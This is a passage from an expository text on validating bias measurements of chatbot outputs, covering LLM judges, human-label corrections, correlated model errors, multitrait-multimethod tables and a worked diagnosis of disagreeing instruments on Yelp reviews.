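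Their best example is SummEval, a set of human ratings of text summaries that researchers often use to validate judges. The original raters scored fluency from 1 to 5 while looking at five summaries together. Later researchers gave judges other definitions of fluency, or none, and used scales such as 1 to 3 or 1 to 100. It is unclear what a correlation between such different measurements shows. Chehbouni and colleagues also cite evidence that correlations can be artificially high when the human raters are very uncertain.

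The main reply is that people are imperfect too, so an LLM judge needs to agree with people only as well as they agree with one another. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) applies this standard to judges that score the accuracy of answers. The average kappa between people was 0.80, and the kappa between people and each judge that passed was 0.78 to 0.82. For that task, such a judge seems about as good as another human rater.

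This is a good answer for accuracy but a weaker one for bias, because people often disagree about what is biased. Agreement among crowd workers was only 0.144 in the word-labelling study mentioned earlier, so a judge that merely matched it would not have achieved much. A single judge also repeats the same error on every text, whereas in a panel of people who make different errors, some of those errors cancel out. Adding more judges may not help much, since Le Jeune and colleagues found that models disagreed with one another less than people did and shared the same pattern of errors across providers.

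Chehbouni and colleagues are therefore right that a high correlation with human labels is not enough to validate an LLM judge. But a judge can still be useful if evaluators know its error rates for each group, even though it may be a poor substitute for a person in other ways.

### When people disagree for good reasons

Some disagreement between raters comes from carelessness or unclear instructions, and the evaluator can reduce it by talking to the raters and rewriting the definition. But raters who understand the definition can still disagree about whether "She's surprisingly good at maths" is condescending. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that validation usually turns several human ratings into one "gold" label, even when more than one rating is reasonable.

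Taking the majority vote of raters' labels can greatly exaggerate a difference between groups. Suppose 3 of 5 raters find each compliment to women condescending, and 2 of 5 find each compliment to men condescending. By majority vote, 100% of the compliments to women and 0% of the compliments to men are condescending. Averaging the labels gives 60% and 40%, which describes the raters' opinions much better.

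The evaluator can also let raters mark every label they consider reasonable, then calculate the group difference twice. The first calculation counts a text as biased if "biased" is the only label marked, and the second counts it if "biased" is among the labels marked. If both differences have the same sign, the disagreement doesn't affect the direction of the result. If the signs differ, the direction depends on how strictly one reads the definition, and the evaluator should report both differences.

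Raters from different backgrounds may disagree systematically. Le Jeune and colleagues recruited raters from one country partly to avoid this, because mixing people with opposing views makes the average rating noisy. Researchers could instead recruit separate panels, including people from the groups the texts describe, and report the group difference for each panel.

### Correcting the rates for each group

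With human labels, an evaluator can estimate a judge's errors and remove their effect. The formula from the section on classifiers gives the observed rate as a function of the true rate, and rearranging it gives:

corrected rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, to LLM judges. The earlier example, in which differential error reversed the sign, shows how it works. The observed rates of toxic replies were 10.7% for group A and 13.8% for group B, with a sensitivity of 80% for both and false-positive rates of 3% and 8%. The correction recovers the true rates:

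- Group A: (10.7 − 3) ÷ (80 − 3) = 10%
- Group B: (13.8 − 8) ÷ (80 − 8) = 8%

The evaluator must use each group's own error rates. A single false-positive rate of about 5.5% for both groups would give corrected rates of 6.9% and 11.1%, which is further from the truth than making no correction. In their conference poster, Lee and colleagues similarly recommend separate corrections when a judge's errors depend on another feature of the texts.

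The trouble is that the evaluator has to estimate the error rates, and small mistakes in them matter. If people label 100 harmless replies for each group, the uncertainty in each corrected rate that comes from the false-positive rate (f) is roughly:

standard error = (1 − true rate) × √(f × (1 − f) ÷ 100) ÷ (sensitivity − f)

The standard error is 2.0 points for group A and 3.5 for group B. The standard error of the difference is therefore √(2.0² + 3.5²), or about 4 points, even if the judge scores millions of replies and the evaluator knows the judge's sensitivity exactly. The true difference is only 2 points, so a typical 95% interval would run from about −6 to +10, and the corrected difference would have the wrong sign about 31% of the time. Correction still helps, because in a large enough study the uncorrected difference would look precise but have the wrong sign almost every time. But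 100 harmless replies per group are too few to show which group the chatbot treats worse.

To get more from a fixed number of labels, Lee and colleagues suggest starting with a pilot sample of about 10 biased and 10 harmless texts, which gives a first estimate of the error rates. The evaluator can then use that estimate to decide how to divide the remaining labels between the two kinds of text. In this example, their rule gives three to four harmless texts for each biased one.

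They also work out when using a corrected judge is better than using the same human labels alone. For a property found in 10% of texts, a judge that is equally accurate on biased and harmless texts has to be right about 93% of the time for the correction to help. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, was accurate enough. GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

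### Prediction-powered inference

The error-rate correction above needs yes-or-no labels, although Lee and colleagues extend it to several categories. Prediction-powered inference also works for average scores on a continuous scale, and is simpler to calculate:

estimate = judge's average on all texts + average of (human score − judge's score) on the labelled texts

If a judge gives replies about women an average stereotyping score of 1.9, but scores the human-labelled replies an average of 0.2 points higher than people do, the corrected estimate is 1.7. The evaluator repeats this for replies about men and takes the difference between the two estimates. The human labels correct the judge's average error, and using the judge to score every text makes the estimates more precise.

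How much this helps depends on how closely the judge's scores follow the human scores. The table shows the standard error of the group difference in the toxicity example when people label 110 random replies about each group and the judge scores a practically unlimited number.

| Method | Standard error |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 3.9 points |
| Error-rate correction | 4.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 3.5 points |

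The error-rate correction does worse than before because a random sample of 110 replies contains only about 10 toxic ones, so the judge's sensitivity is also uncertain. It does even worse than using human labels alone, consistent with Baumann and colleagues' finding that human labels alone worked best on average. Prediction-powered inference does slightly better than human labels alone, but only because of group A. For group B, the judge has so many false positives that its scores add more noise than they remove, and giving them less weight would improve the estimate.

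None of these methods can reliably detect a 2-point difference with so few labels. To have an 80% chance of finding it, the evaluator would need about 3,200 human labels per group without the judge, or about 2,600 with prediction-powered inference.

The methods also make different assumptions about the labelled texts. Prediction-powered inference requires them to be representative of all the texts, so an evaluator who labelled extra flagged replies has to weight them as in the sampling example. If the labelled set comes from an older study in which bias was more common, the judge's average error will probably be different too, and the estimate will be wrong. Lee and colleagues show in simulations that the error-rate correction still works in that case, as long as the judge's sensitivity and false-positive rate have not changed. But these rates can easily change. For example, if the older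 texts contain mostly crude insults and the new ones mostly subtle stereotypes, the judge will miss more of the new ones.

Both methods treat the human labels as correct. If the raters are harsher on texts about one group, the correction will reproduce their error. Collecting more labels from the same raters will make the estimate more precise but won't remove that error.

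## When agreement between instruments is evidence of a real difference

Human labels are expensive, and raters can share an error too, so evaluators often use a second instrument to check a result. If a chatbot's letters for women score as warmer on both a word list and an LLM judge, the difference seems more likely to be real than if it had appeared on only one of them. How much more likely depends on why the two instruments agree.

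### The argument and its premises

Spelled out, the argument from agreement runs:

1. Two separately built instruments give the same sign.
2. They would be unlikely to do so if each were only showing its own errors.
3. So the difference between the groups is probably real.

The first premise is about the history of the instruments, which a table of results does not show. It also requires that the evaluator chose both instruments in advance. If someone already has a judge's result and tries five word lists that measure only noise, there is a 97% chance that at least one list will give a result with the same sign.

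Agreement between two instruments on a single comparison is weak evidence of a real difference. If their results reflected only unrelated errors, they would still agree on the direction of the difference half the time. Agreement over many comparisons is stronger evidence, because instruments showing only unrelated errors would agree on all of ten comparisons only about once in 1,000 tries, as long as the same errors do not carry over from one comparison to the next.

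### Working the numbers

Suppose the letters are equally likely to be warmer for women or for men, and each instrument gets the direction right 80% of the time, with independent errors. If the letters are warmer for women, the chance that both instruments get the direction right is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If they are warmer for men, the chance that both are wrong is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. When both instruments indicate women, the odds that the letters are warmer for women are therefore 0.64 to 0.04, or 16 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for a single instrument.

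Now suppose the second instrument copies the first half the time and otherwise works independently. When the first is right, the second agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.9. When the first is wrong, the second still agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. The odds are now (0.8 × 0.9) to (0.2 × 0.6), which is 6 to 1. In general, if each instrument is right with probability a and the second copies the first with probability c:

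odds = a ÷ (1 − a) × [c + (1 − c)a] ÷ [c + (1 − c)(1 − a)]

| How often the second copies the first | Odds that the shared sign is right | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 16 to 1 | 94% |
| 10% of the time | 11.7 to 1 | 92% |
| 25% | 8.5 to 1 | 89% |
| 50% | 6 to 1 | 86% |
| 75% | 4.75 to 1 | 83% |
| Always | 4 to 1 | 80% |

Even a little copying makes agreement much weaker evidence of a real difference. The copying need not be literal, because c in this model equals the correlation between the two instruments' errors, whatever causes it.

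The 80% accuracy figure has to come from another source, such as a comparison with human labels. If two independent instruments are each right 60% of the time, their agreement gives odds of only 2.25 to 1 that they are right, and at 50% it gives no information. Frequent agreement doesn't prove accuracy, because two independent instruments with 80% accuracy agree on 68% of comparisons, and so do two useless ones if one copies the other 36% of the time. If the evaluator does know the accuracy, very high agreement is a sign of correlated errors. For example, two instruments that are each right 80% of the time and agree on 84% of comparisons have errors with a correlation of 0.5.

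The calculation also assumes that a difference exists. Suppose instead that the evaluator starts with a 50% chance of no difference and a 25% chance of a difference in each direction, and that when there is no difference, each instrument is equally likely to give either sign. After two independent instruments agree on "women", there is a 54% chance that the letters really are warmer for women, a 42% chance that there is no difference, and a 3% chance that the difference is in the opposite direction. Agreement is therefore much better at ruling out the opposite direction than at showing that a difference exists.

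Agreement can also give odds higher than 16 to 1. If the evaluator knows that the word list tends to exaggerate women's warmth and the judge tends to understate it, the two will rarely be wrong in the same direction. If they do so 1% of the time instead of 4%, the odds rise to 61 to 1. A second instrument with a known opposite weakness is therefore more useful than one that is merely different.

### How instruments come to share errors

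| What the instruments share | How it makes them agree | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Words | Two lists both count the noun "patient" as praise | Remove the shared words from one list and rerun it |
| Categories | The judge's prompt defines warmth with the list's own examples | Have someone who has not seen the list write the criteria |
| An author | The judge model also drafted the word list | Use a list that people wrote |
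| Training data | A classifier and a judge learned the same association from the same web text | Add an instrument that does not learn from text, such as a plain count |
| Prompts and replies | Both instruments score the same lucky or unlucky sample | Score fresh replies to new prompts |
| A confound | Longer replies raise both scores | Compare replies of similar length |

Scoring the same replies is the fairest way to compare two instruments, so it is easy to overlook that it does not give two separate pieces of evidence about the chatbot. Suppose the chatbot treats everyone alike, but by chance its 500 replies about women are slightly warmer than its 500 about men. Two perfect instruments would both detect this chance difference.

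Length is a common confound. If the chatbot writes longer letters for women, a raw count of warm words will favour women, and so will a judge that takes length for enthusiasm. Dividing by the number of words corrects the list but not the judge. (If longer letters help applicants, though, the difference in length is a finding in its own right.)

Some agreement comes from running a single instrument several times. *BiasLab* (2026) tested language models on six workplace topics in twelve languages. On every topic, the scores for all twelve languages had the same sign, although they differed by as much as 0.84 on a scale from −2 to +2. If each sign were decided by a coin toss, all twelve would match only about once in 2,000 tries, so chance is a poor explanation, and the pattern clearly does not come from English alone. But every language was tested with the same framework and scoring, so a flaw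 in either could produce the wrong sign in all twelve.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

Judges from different companies may not be independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

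Random choice is a low baseline for agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, to people as well as to models. Twenty models also rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and their differences from human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Some of that correlation arises because a human rating that is too low makes every model seem to rate that résumé too high, even if the models are independent. The multiple-choice results are less affected by this problem, and they also suggest that the models' errors are correlated.

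Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured what this does to a panel. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the majority view of 100 people counted as correct. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, and the formula that gave the effective number of words on a list also gives the effective number of judges:

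9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2

With that correlation, adding more judges could not bring the total above about 2.6. The panel was right 72% of the time, while independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong on 9.1% of the pairs.

Using models from different companies hardly lowered the correlation, which averaged 0.39 between families and about 0.44 within them. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raised the average to 0.46.

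Many of these sentence pairs may be ambiguous, and the judges' shared "errors" may be defensible readings, but this explains little of the problem. On the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, Kohli found that the effective number of judges rose only to 2.7. Human panels were estimated at 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, but this comparison is less secure because the calculation drew their labels at random from the pool, which hides any tendency of particular people to make the same mistakes.

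Agreement among repeated verdicts from one judge is even weaker evidence. Yang and colleagues sampled several verdicts from the same model and found error correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 judges and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax judges. At a correlation of 0.7, five verdicts provide about as much information as 1.3 independent ones. Panels of different models also did worse than independent judges would have.

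If two judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors have a correlation of 0.39, the odds that they are right when they agree are about 7 to 1, instead of the 16 to 1 expected if their errors were independent. This is only a rough guide for bias scores, because these studies counted errors on single items. A shared bias against one group can reverse the sign of a group difference, and a panel could have more or less of that bias than its overall error correlation suggests.

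Kotte (2026), in *Two Wrongs, No Right*, gives an example of models erring in the same direction. Three small open models labelled 280 tweets about abortion as for, against or neither. People had labelled 67.5% of the tweets as against. With a neutral prompt, the models labelled 27.9%, 43.9% and 43.9% as against, so a researcher using any of the three would have concluded that opponents were a minority. Across four prompts per model, 11 of the 12 estimates were below 50%. The models had labelled as "neither" many tweets that people had labelled as for or against.

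The same models disagreed on hate speech. The true rate was 43%, but two models estimated 75% and 71%. The third estimated exactly 43%, but only because its errors cancelled out: it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the others. These models have 7 billion parameters and are far weaker than current judges, but the abortion result should still worry evaluators, because the models agreed and comparing them would not have revealed the mistake.

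People can also lean the same way. In *The Judge Knows When It Knows*, a report from the company Squoosh, Dooskin (2026) asked LLM judges which of two versions of a web page had won a real test with customers. Judges with different models or prompts agreed closely with one another (kappa of 0.74 to 0.88) but only weakly with the real outcomes (about 0.2). Fifteen human experts also agreed with one another (0.53) but did no better than chance at predicting the winners. Dooskin attributes the agreement to folk wisdom about web design that both the judges and the experts have learned. Ideas about which remarks are sexist could spread in the same way, and bias research has no equivalent of the customer test to check them against.

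### When two automated instruments agree and people do not

LLM judges often agree with each other more than the people they replace do. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) reports an agreement of 0.41 among three LLM judges scoring the comprehensiveness of legal reasoning, compared with 0.09 among three human annotators. Each judge's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.16 to 0.33. The paper concludes that the judges follow a shared pattern of their own. That may be right, but the human annotators agreed so little that even a perfect judge's scores would correlate with the average of their three ratings at only about 0.5.

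*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) had more reliable human ratings and compared a self-report questionnaire with ratings by LLM judges and by people. In the questionnaire, 25 models described their own behaviour by answering 300 items 30 times each. Their answers yielded five traits, including verbosity, guardedness (caution and refusals) and responsiveness (how far a model adapts to the user and engages with the request). Contreras then collected 2,500 replies from the same models to ordinary requests. Three LLM judges rated all the replies, and 151 people rated 300 of them.

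For responsiveness, the models' questionnaire descriptions of themselves correlated at 0.53 with the LLM judges' ratings but only 0.18 with the human ratings. Without the human ratings, the questionnaire and the judges would have seemed to support each other. The correlation between them remained intact (0.67) after adjusting for length, formatting and exclamation marks, so these features do not appear to explain the agreement.

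This evidence is weaker than it may seem. The gap between 0.53 and 0.18 has a p-value of 0.04, from a single test not corrected for the number of traits. The sample was 25 models, and Contreras calls the pattern suggestive. The judges also agreed fairly well with people on responsiveness (0.59). On the other four traits, self-reports did not clearly match either the judges or the people. The human averages rest on fewer replies and are noisier, but correcting for unreliability raises the 0.18 only to 0.26.

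In the same study, the judges' ratings of verbosity correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings, so length may confound judges' ratings more than people's. A word list for refusals correlated negatively with human ratings of guardedness (−0.42), but its correlation with the models' self-reports was positive, though uncertain (+0.39). Contreras discarded the list, but without the human ratings it might have seemed to give the questionnaire modest support.

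### The multitrait-multimethod table

The psychologists Campbell and Fiske (1959) argued in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* that agreement between two measures of the same construct cannot be interpreted on its own. Researchers also need to measure a different construct with the same methods, to see whether the agreement is specific to the first.

Suppose an evaluator scores recommendation letters for warmth and for competence, using a word list and an LLM judge for each. That gives four sets of scores and six correlations between them. Here are two invented outcomes:

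| Correlation across letters | What the scores share | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth by list, warmth by judge | Construct | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Competence by list, competence by judge | Construct | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Warmth by list, competence by judge | Neither | 0.15 | 0.52 |
| Competence by list, warmth by judge | Neither | 0.10 | 0.48 |
| Warmth by list, competence by list | Instrument | 0.25 | 0.60 |
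| Warmth by judge, competence by judge | Instrument | 0.40 | 0.80 |

In outcome 1, the warmth list follows the judge's warmth scores much more closely than its competence scores. In outcome 2, it follows both about equally, so the list and the judge are probably measuring something general, such as length or enthusiasm. An evaluator who calculated only the top two rows would miss this difference and conclude that convergence was equally good in both outcomes.

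Campbell and Fiske require correlations between different instruments measuring the same construct to be clearly above zero, higher than correlations between different constructs measured by different instruments, and preferably higher than correlations between different constructs measured by the same instrument. Outcome 1 meets all three criteria. They also want the pattern of correlations among constructs to stay the same whichever instruments are used, which can be checked only with at least three constructs.

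In real data, two measures of the same trait often correlate no more strongly than measures of different traits. In reanalysed data from a 1934 study, pupils' ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty had a correlation of 0.74. Rated courtesy had a correlation of only 0.13 with courtesy on a word-association test, and rated honesty had a correlation of 0.14 with the same test. The ratings mostly showed whom the pupils liked, or something equally general. An LLM judge has the same problem if its scores under several headings all reflect one general impression.

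The table also helps when the instruments are not fully independent, as is usual. Campbell and Fiske treat independence as a matter of degree. Agreement is evidence of reliability when the methods are very similar and of validity when they are very different. Agreement between two LLM judges with the same prompt is therefore mainly evidence of reliability. If a shared confound raises all the correlations between instruments by a similar amount, the evaluator can still check whether those for the same construct are higher than the rest. But this check would not detect a shared error that affects only one construct. If the list and the judge both count "caring" as warmth when it describes a nurse's duties, the error will raise only the correlation between their warmth scores.

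The second construct should be something people could confuse with the first. Van der Wal and colleagues give the example of gender bias and grammatical gender. In Spanish, two instruments might agree on gender bias because both react to feminine word endings, and a separate count of those endings would reveal this.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original method relies on raw correlations, which measurement error distorts, and has no formal significance tests. A short word list could therefore seem to disagree with a judge just because the list is noisy. Marsh and colleagues instead estimate the correlations after removing measurement error, which requires several separate indicators of each construct, and then test each criterion statistically. An evaluator could get such indicators by splitting a word list into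 parts and writing several questions for the judge.

An evaluator making a claim about groups should put the group differences in the same kind of table, because two instruments can correlate highly across letters and still share an error that favours women's letters. It helps to include a property that ought not to differ between groups, such as whether the letter gets the applicant's job title right. If both instruments find women's letters warmer, more competent and also more accurate about job titles, their agreement on warmth is much weaker evidence of a real difference.

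### A validation plan that could not test convergence

Bommasani and Liang (2022), in *Trustworthy Social Bias Measurement*, tried to run a full set of validity tests on a bias measure. They define social bias as the distance between a concept's observed associations with each group and a reference that the researcher chooses. Suppose "nurse" appears in 60 passages with female words and in 40 with male words. If the reference is equal association, the bias is (60 − 40) ÷ 100 = 0.2. If the reference is the actual share of women among nurses, the same text could be biased towards men. Bommasani and Liang built versions of the measure for text, word vectors and language models' internal representations, and tested them against eight criteria.

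| Criterion | What they did |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Checked that jobs with well-known stereotypes came out as expected |
| Content validity | Compared the formula with their definition of bias |
| Convergent validity | Compared human and automated versions of their own text measure |
| Predictive validity | Compared bias in word vectors with US employment figures |
| Hypothesis validity | Used the measure to study whether training amplifies bias and whether "debiasing" works |
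| Consequential validity | Got the measure into the HELM benchmark and planned to follow its effects |
| Agreement between annotators | Had five researchers label 40 passages (kappa 0.79) |
| Sensitivity | Shortened the word lists and changed the formula |

The convergence test was meant to compare the new measure with other credible measures of bias. Bommasani and Liang decided that there were none, because nobody had tested the earlier measures rigorously and those measures gave very different results. In the published version (2024), they write that "we cannot apply this criterion".

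As a substitute, they compared two ways of deciding which gender a Wikipedia passage links to a profession. People read the passages in one version, and a program looked for gendered words in the other. Across eight professions, the two versions' scores had a rank correlation of 0.90 when the passages were three sentences long. The published scores match just as closely without "businessman" and "businesswoman", whose names already indicate a gender. The main weakness is that both versions apply the same formula to the same encyclopedia. The result is therefore good evidence that the program can replace human readers, but it provides little evidence about whether the formula captures bias.

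Refusing to run the original test is stricter than necessary. An instrument can add evidence even if it isn't trustworthy on its own. If two independent instruments are each right 60% of the time, their agreement turns even odds into odds of 2.25 to 1. But someone has to show that the instruments are better than chance and that their errors are independent, and nobody had shown this for the earlier bias measures.

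The employment comparison comes closer to independent agreement, because the census does not use word vectors. Between 1900 and 2000, the average gender bias in each decade's word vectors correlated at 0.83 with the gender imbalance in US jobs. That figure is based on about ten decades, and any two quantities that changed steadily over the century would correlate. The comparison across 104 professions at a single time avoids this problem, and it gave correlations of 0.42 for gender and 0.37 for race. None of the eight criteria requires discriminant evidence, so the measure may also track something else about those professions, such as their pay or how often people write about them.

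## Finding out why instruments disagree

Bias measures usually agree only weakly in published comparisons, so it is common for a word list and an LLM judge to give opposite results. One instrument may be wrong, or the two may have scored different texts or measured different things.

### How often bias measures agree

An early comparison, *Why Don't Prompt-Based Fairness Metrics Correlate?* (Zayed, Mordido and colleagues, 2024), ran three bias tests on ten models from the GPT-2 era and just after. The tests, BOLD, HONEST and HolisticBias, give a model prompts about different groups and score what it writes. HolisticBias covers a wider range of groups than the other two. The correlation between the tests was only 0.30 for gender bias and 0.18 for religious bias.

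They gave six reasons. Three concern the prompts' grammar, word choice, and source. The fourth is that some prompts are more likely than others to provoke hostile replies. The last two are that the tests quantify bias differently and cover different groups. For example, BOLD's gender prompts are about American actors and actresses, while HolisticBias includes non-binary and transgender people.

As a fix, they proposed having three language models paraphrase the prompts, trying many combinations of paraphrases, and keeping those on which the tests agreed best. The correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.98. This is poor evidence that the tests measure the same thing, because the method selects for agreement, just as trying word lists until one matches the judge would. Agreement also improved when the tests covered the same groups, which is a more useful result.

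In *Quantifying Metric and Model Agreement in Bias Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Asgari, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared seven bias metrics across eight models and nine collections of text. Even metrics of the same kind were often independent of each other. HONEST, which counts hurtful words, was independent of metrics based on toxicity. The Context Association Test and Language Modeling Bias, which both use the probabilities that models give to words, were also uncorrelated. DeepSeek's models produced bias rankings opposite to those of most other models, so the measured agreement between two metrics could depend on which models a study includes.

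*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models using three methods: the multiple-choice test BBQ, an LLM judge and a sentiment classifier. On nationality bias, Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third with the classifier. Mistral Large did well only on BBQ.

None of these studies tests many models. With eight models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.74 to be statistically significant, and with five, only a perfect correlation is enough. A correlation of 0.3 across ten models has a 95% interval from about −0.4 to +0.8. The studies show that an evaluator cannot assume two bias measures will agree, but they are too small to distinguish moderate agreement from none.

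### Five checks, in order

The order matters because a failure at an early check can make the later ones meaningless.

Instruments may disagree because they score different texts. Zayed and colleagues measured bias as variation in toxicity between groups, so much of the disagreement they found probably came from the prompts and groups rather than the scoring. Berrayana and colleagues used the same nationalities for every method but different prompts. BBQ had 3,080 questions about nationality, the judge scored replies to about 350 leading questions such as "Why do women tend to be too dramatic?", and the classifier scored replies to 300 filled-in templates. We therefore cannot tell from their rankings how much of the disagreement comes from the instruments.

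Rescoring one set of replies with both instruments solves this problem. If the tests need different formats, an evaluator can convert the items. *Agree to Disagree?* (2025) does this for misgendering by turning fill-in-the-blank templates into prompts for free writing, so that tests based on probabilities and on generated text can run in parallel.

Two instruments can also appear to disagree because their scales run in opposite directions. Berrayana and colleagues describe their judge's rating as the severity of bias, but also say that an output rated below the cut-off counts as biased. Anyone reusing that judge should first score a few obvious cases to see which way its scale runs.

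**Do they define bias alike?** One BBQ item describes a party at which a British guest was rude and an Iranian guest was not, then asks who is a rude guest. Llama 3.1 8B replied that this was not answerable. BBQ marked it wrong, because the text identifies the British guest. Berrayana and colleagues suggest that such caution lowered Llama's BBQ score, while the judge and the classifier tend to reward it. That would be a difference of definition: BBQ counts correct answers, and the judge looks for generalisations about groups. (The judge was also Llama 3.1 70B, a larger model from the same family, so favouritism is another possible explanation.)

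**Is one too noisy to correlate with anything?** Random error lowers a correlation in a predictable way:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

Here reliability means an instrument's correlation with an equally good repeat of itself. If a short word list has a reliability of 0.3 and a judge has 0.8, their scores cannot correlate above about 0.49 even if they measure exactly the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.25 would then correspond to a correlation of about 0.5 without measurement error.

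Noise can also make instruments appear to disagree about group differences. Two results may be consistent even if only one shows a significant difference. The evaluator should put both results on a common scale and calculate an interval for the gap between them.

**Does one have differential error?** If both instruments give yes-or-no labels, the texts on which they conflict account for the whole gap between their results, because texts that both flag or both pass add the same amount to each rate. In this invented example, a word list and a judge label the same replies:

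| | Women | Men | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag | 4% | 5% | |
| Only the list flags | 8% | 3% | |
| Only the judge flags | 2% | 4% | |
| Rate by the list | 12% | 8% | +4 |
| Rate by the judge | 6% | 9% | −3 |

The evaluator has people read a sample of the conflicting replies about each group. The readers find bias in a quarter of the replies about women that only the list flagged, and in a third of those about men. For replies that only the judge flagged, the shares are half and three quarters. If the instruments are right wherever they agree, the true rates are 4 + 2 + 1 = 7% for women and 5 + 1 + 3 = 9% for men, so the judge has the right sign and the list's result was an error. This method uses human labels efficiently but cannot detect mistakes that both instruments make, so the evaluator should also have people label some of the replies on which the instruments agree.

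**Which words or passages account for the gap?** For a word list, this is in the table of per-word differences described earlier. For a classifier or judge, the evaluator can compare the words in texts it scored high with the words in the other texts, or ask the judge to quote its evidence.

### When a disagreement refutes a result

What the disagreement means for a published result depends on its cause.

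| Cause | What happens to the result |
|---|---|
| Different texts | It stands for its own prompts, and the comparison says little about the instruments |
| Different definitions | Both results can be true, but each needs a more exact name |
| Noise | The noisy instrument neither supports nor refutes the other |
| Differential error | It falls if correcting the error removes or reverses the difference |
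| A few words | It shrinks to a finding about those words |

A disagreement refutes a result only when both instruments are meant to measure the same construct in the same texts and there is evidence, usually from human labels, that one of them is wrong. Suppose a word-list count shows more praise in letters about women than in letters about men, and an LLM judge's ratings show more stereotyping in the letters about women. Both results can be right, because praising a woman for her patience with clerical work is both praise and a stereotype. Averaging the two into one "bias score" would hide both effects.

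If the evaluator cannot find out why the instruments disagree, they should report that the direction of the measured bias depends on the instrument. Choosing whichever instrument gives the more plausible result would only add the evaluator's expectations to the finding.

### A worked diagnosis: bias in city reviews

*Origins of City Reputation* (Hilman and Koltai, 2026) is unusually useful for diagnosing why instruments disagree. Hilman and Koltai scored 100,000 Yelp reviews of businesses in ten US cities with two instruments, both using a five-point scale from 0 to 1. One was a corpus-based tool built from classifiers, word lists and fixed rules. The other was an LLM agent in which Gemma 4 31B quoted evidence and gave a score, and a second call to the same model checked it. They ran the agent with zero, one and five worked examples in its prompt.

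| Property | Rank correlation between tool and agent |
|---|---|
| Credibility | 0.65 to 0.67 |
| Explicit bias | 0.19 to 0.26 |
| Implicit bias | 0.20 to 0.21 |
| Plausibility | 0.08 at most |
| Overall trust (credibility and plausibility combined) | 0.04 to 0.05 |

The last row shows why a diagnosis should start with separate scores. Looking only at overall trust would have hidden the instruments' good agreement on half of it.

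Both instruments received the same reviews, so the texts do not explain the disagreement. (The tool ignored anything after the 60th sentence, but few reviews are that long.)

The definitions explain much more of the disagreement. Both instruments' stated definitions treated bias as an unfair or unsupported statement about people or places and excluded strong opinions about an experience. But the tool's rules gave a review an implicit bias score of at least 0.25 if it contained a single generalising word such as "never". By that rule, "the food never arrived" is mildly biased. The tool found implicit bias in two thirds of the reviews, while the agent with no examples found it in 7%.

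"Plausibility" also had two meanings. The agent considered whether a story was realistic, but the tool checked only whether sentences contradicted each other, and scored each review by its worst pair. It gave 35% of reviews the lowest score. A ten-sentence review has 45 pairs, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per pair would give it a 36% chance of at least one false contradiction. This method penalises whichever group has the longer texts, as does counting replies with at least one match.

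Random error seems to explain little of the disagreement. The agent's overall bias scores correlated at 0.56 to 0.83 across its three prompts, and the tool follows fixed rules. Even if the agent's reliability were only 0.56, its scores could still correlate with the tool's at up to about 0.75.

When one instrument gives nearly every text a zero, the ties limit how high the rank correlation can be. Judging from the published score distributions, the correlation for implicit bias could not have been much above 0.4 with the zero-example agent, even if every review it flagged had been among the tool's highest scorers. The observed 0.2 is therefore less weak than it looks. But with five examples the agent flagged 20% of reviews, which raises the limit to about 0.7. The correlation stayed at 0.2, so the instruments were responding to different things.

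The tool mostly measured how strongly people complain and generalise, while the agent measured statements about who people are. The reviews that the tool scored as biased stood out for the words "never", "always", "rude", "worst" and "ridiculous". When given no examples or one example, the agent quoted "hipster", "ghetto", "homeless", "girls" and names of nationalities.

The agent was also inconsistent about what it counted as biased. With five examples in its prompt, it quoted biased wording in 21% of reviews, up from 7–8%, and its most distinctive word became "best". One of the added examples scored "the best pizza in the city, nothing else even comes close" as mildly biased, and the agent seems to have applied that label to ordinary praise as well. An evaluator who puts examples in a judge's prompt should therefore remove them one at a time and see whether the flagged words change.

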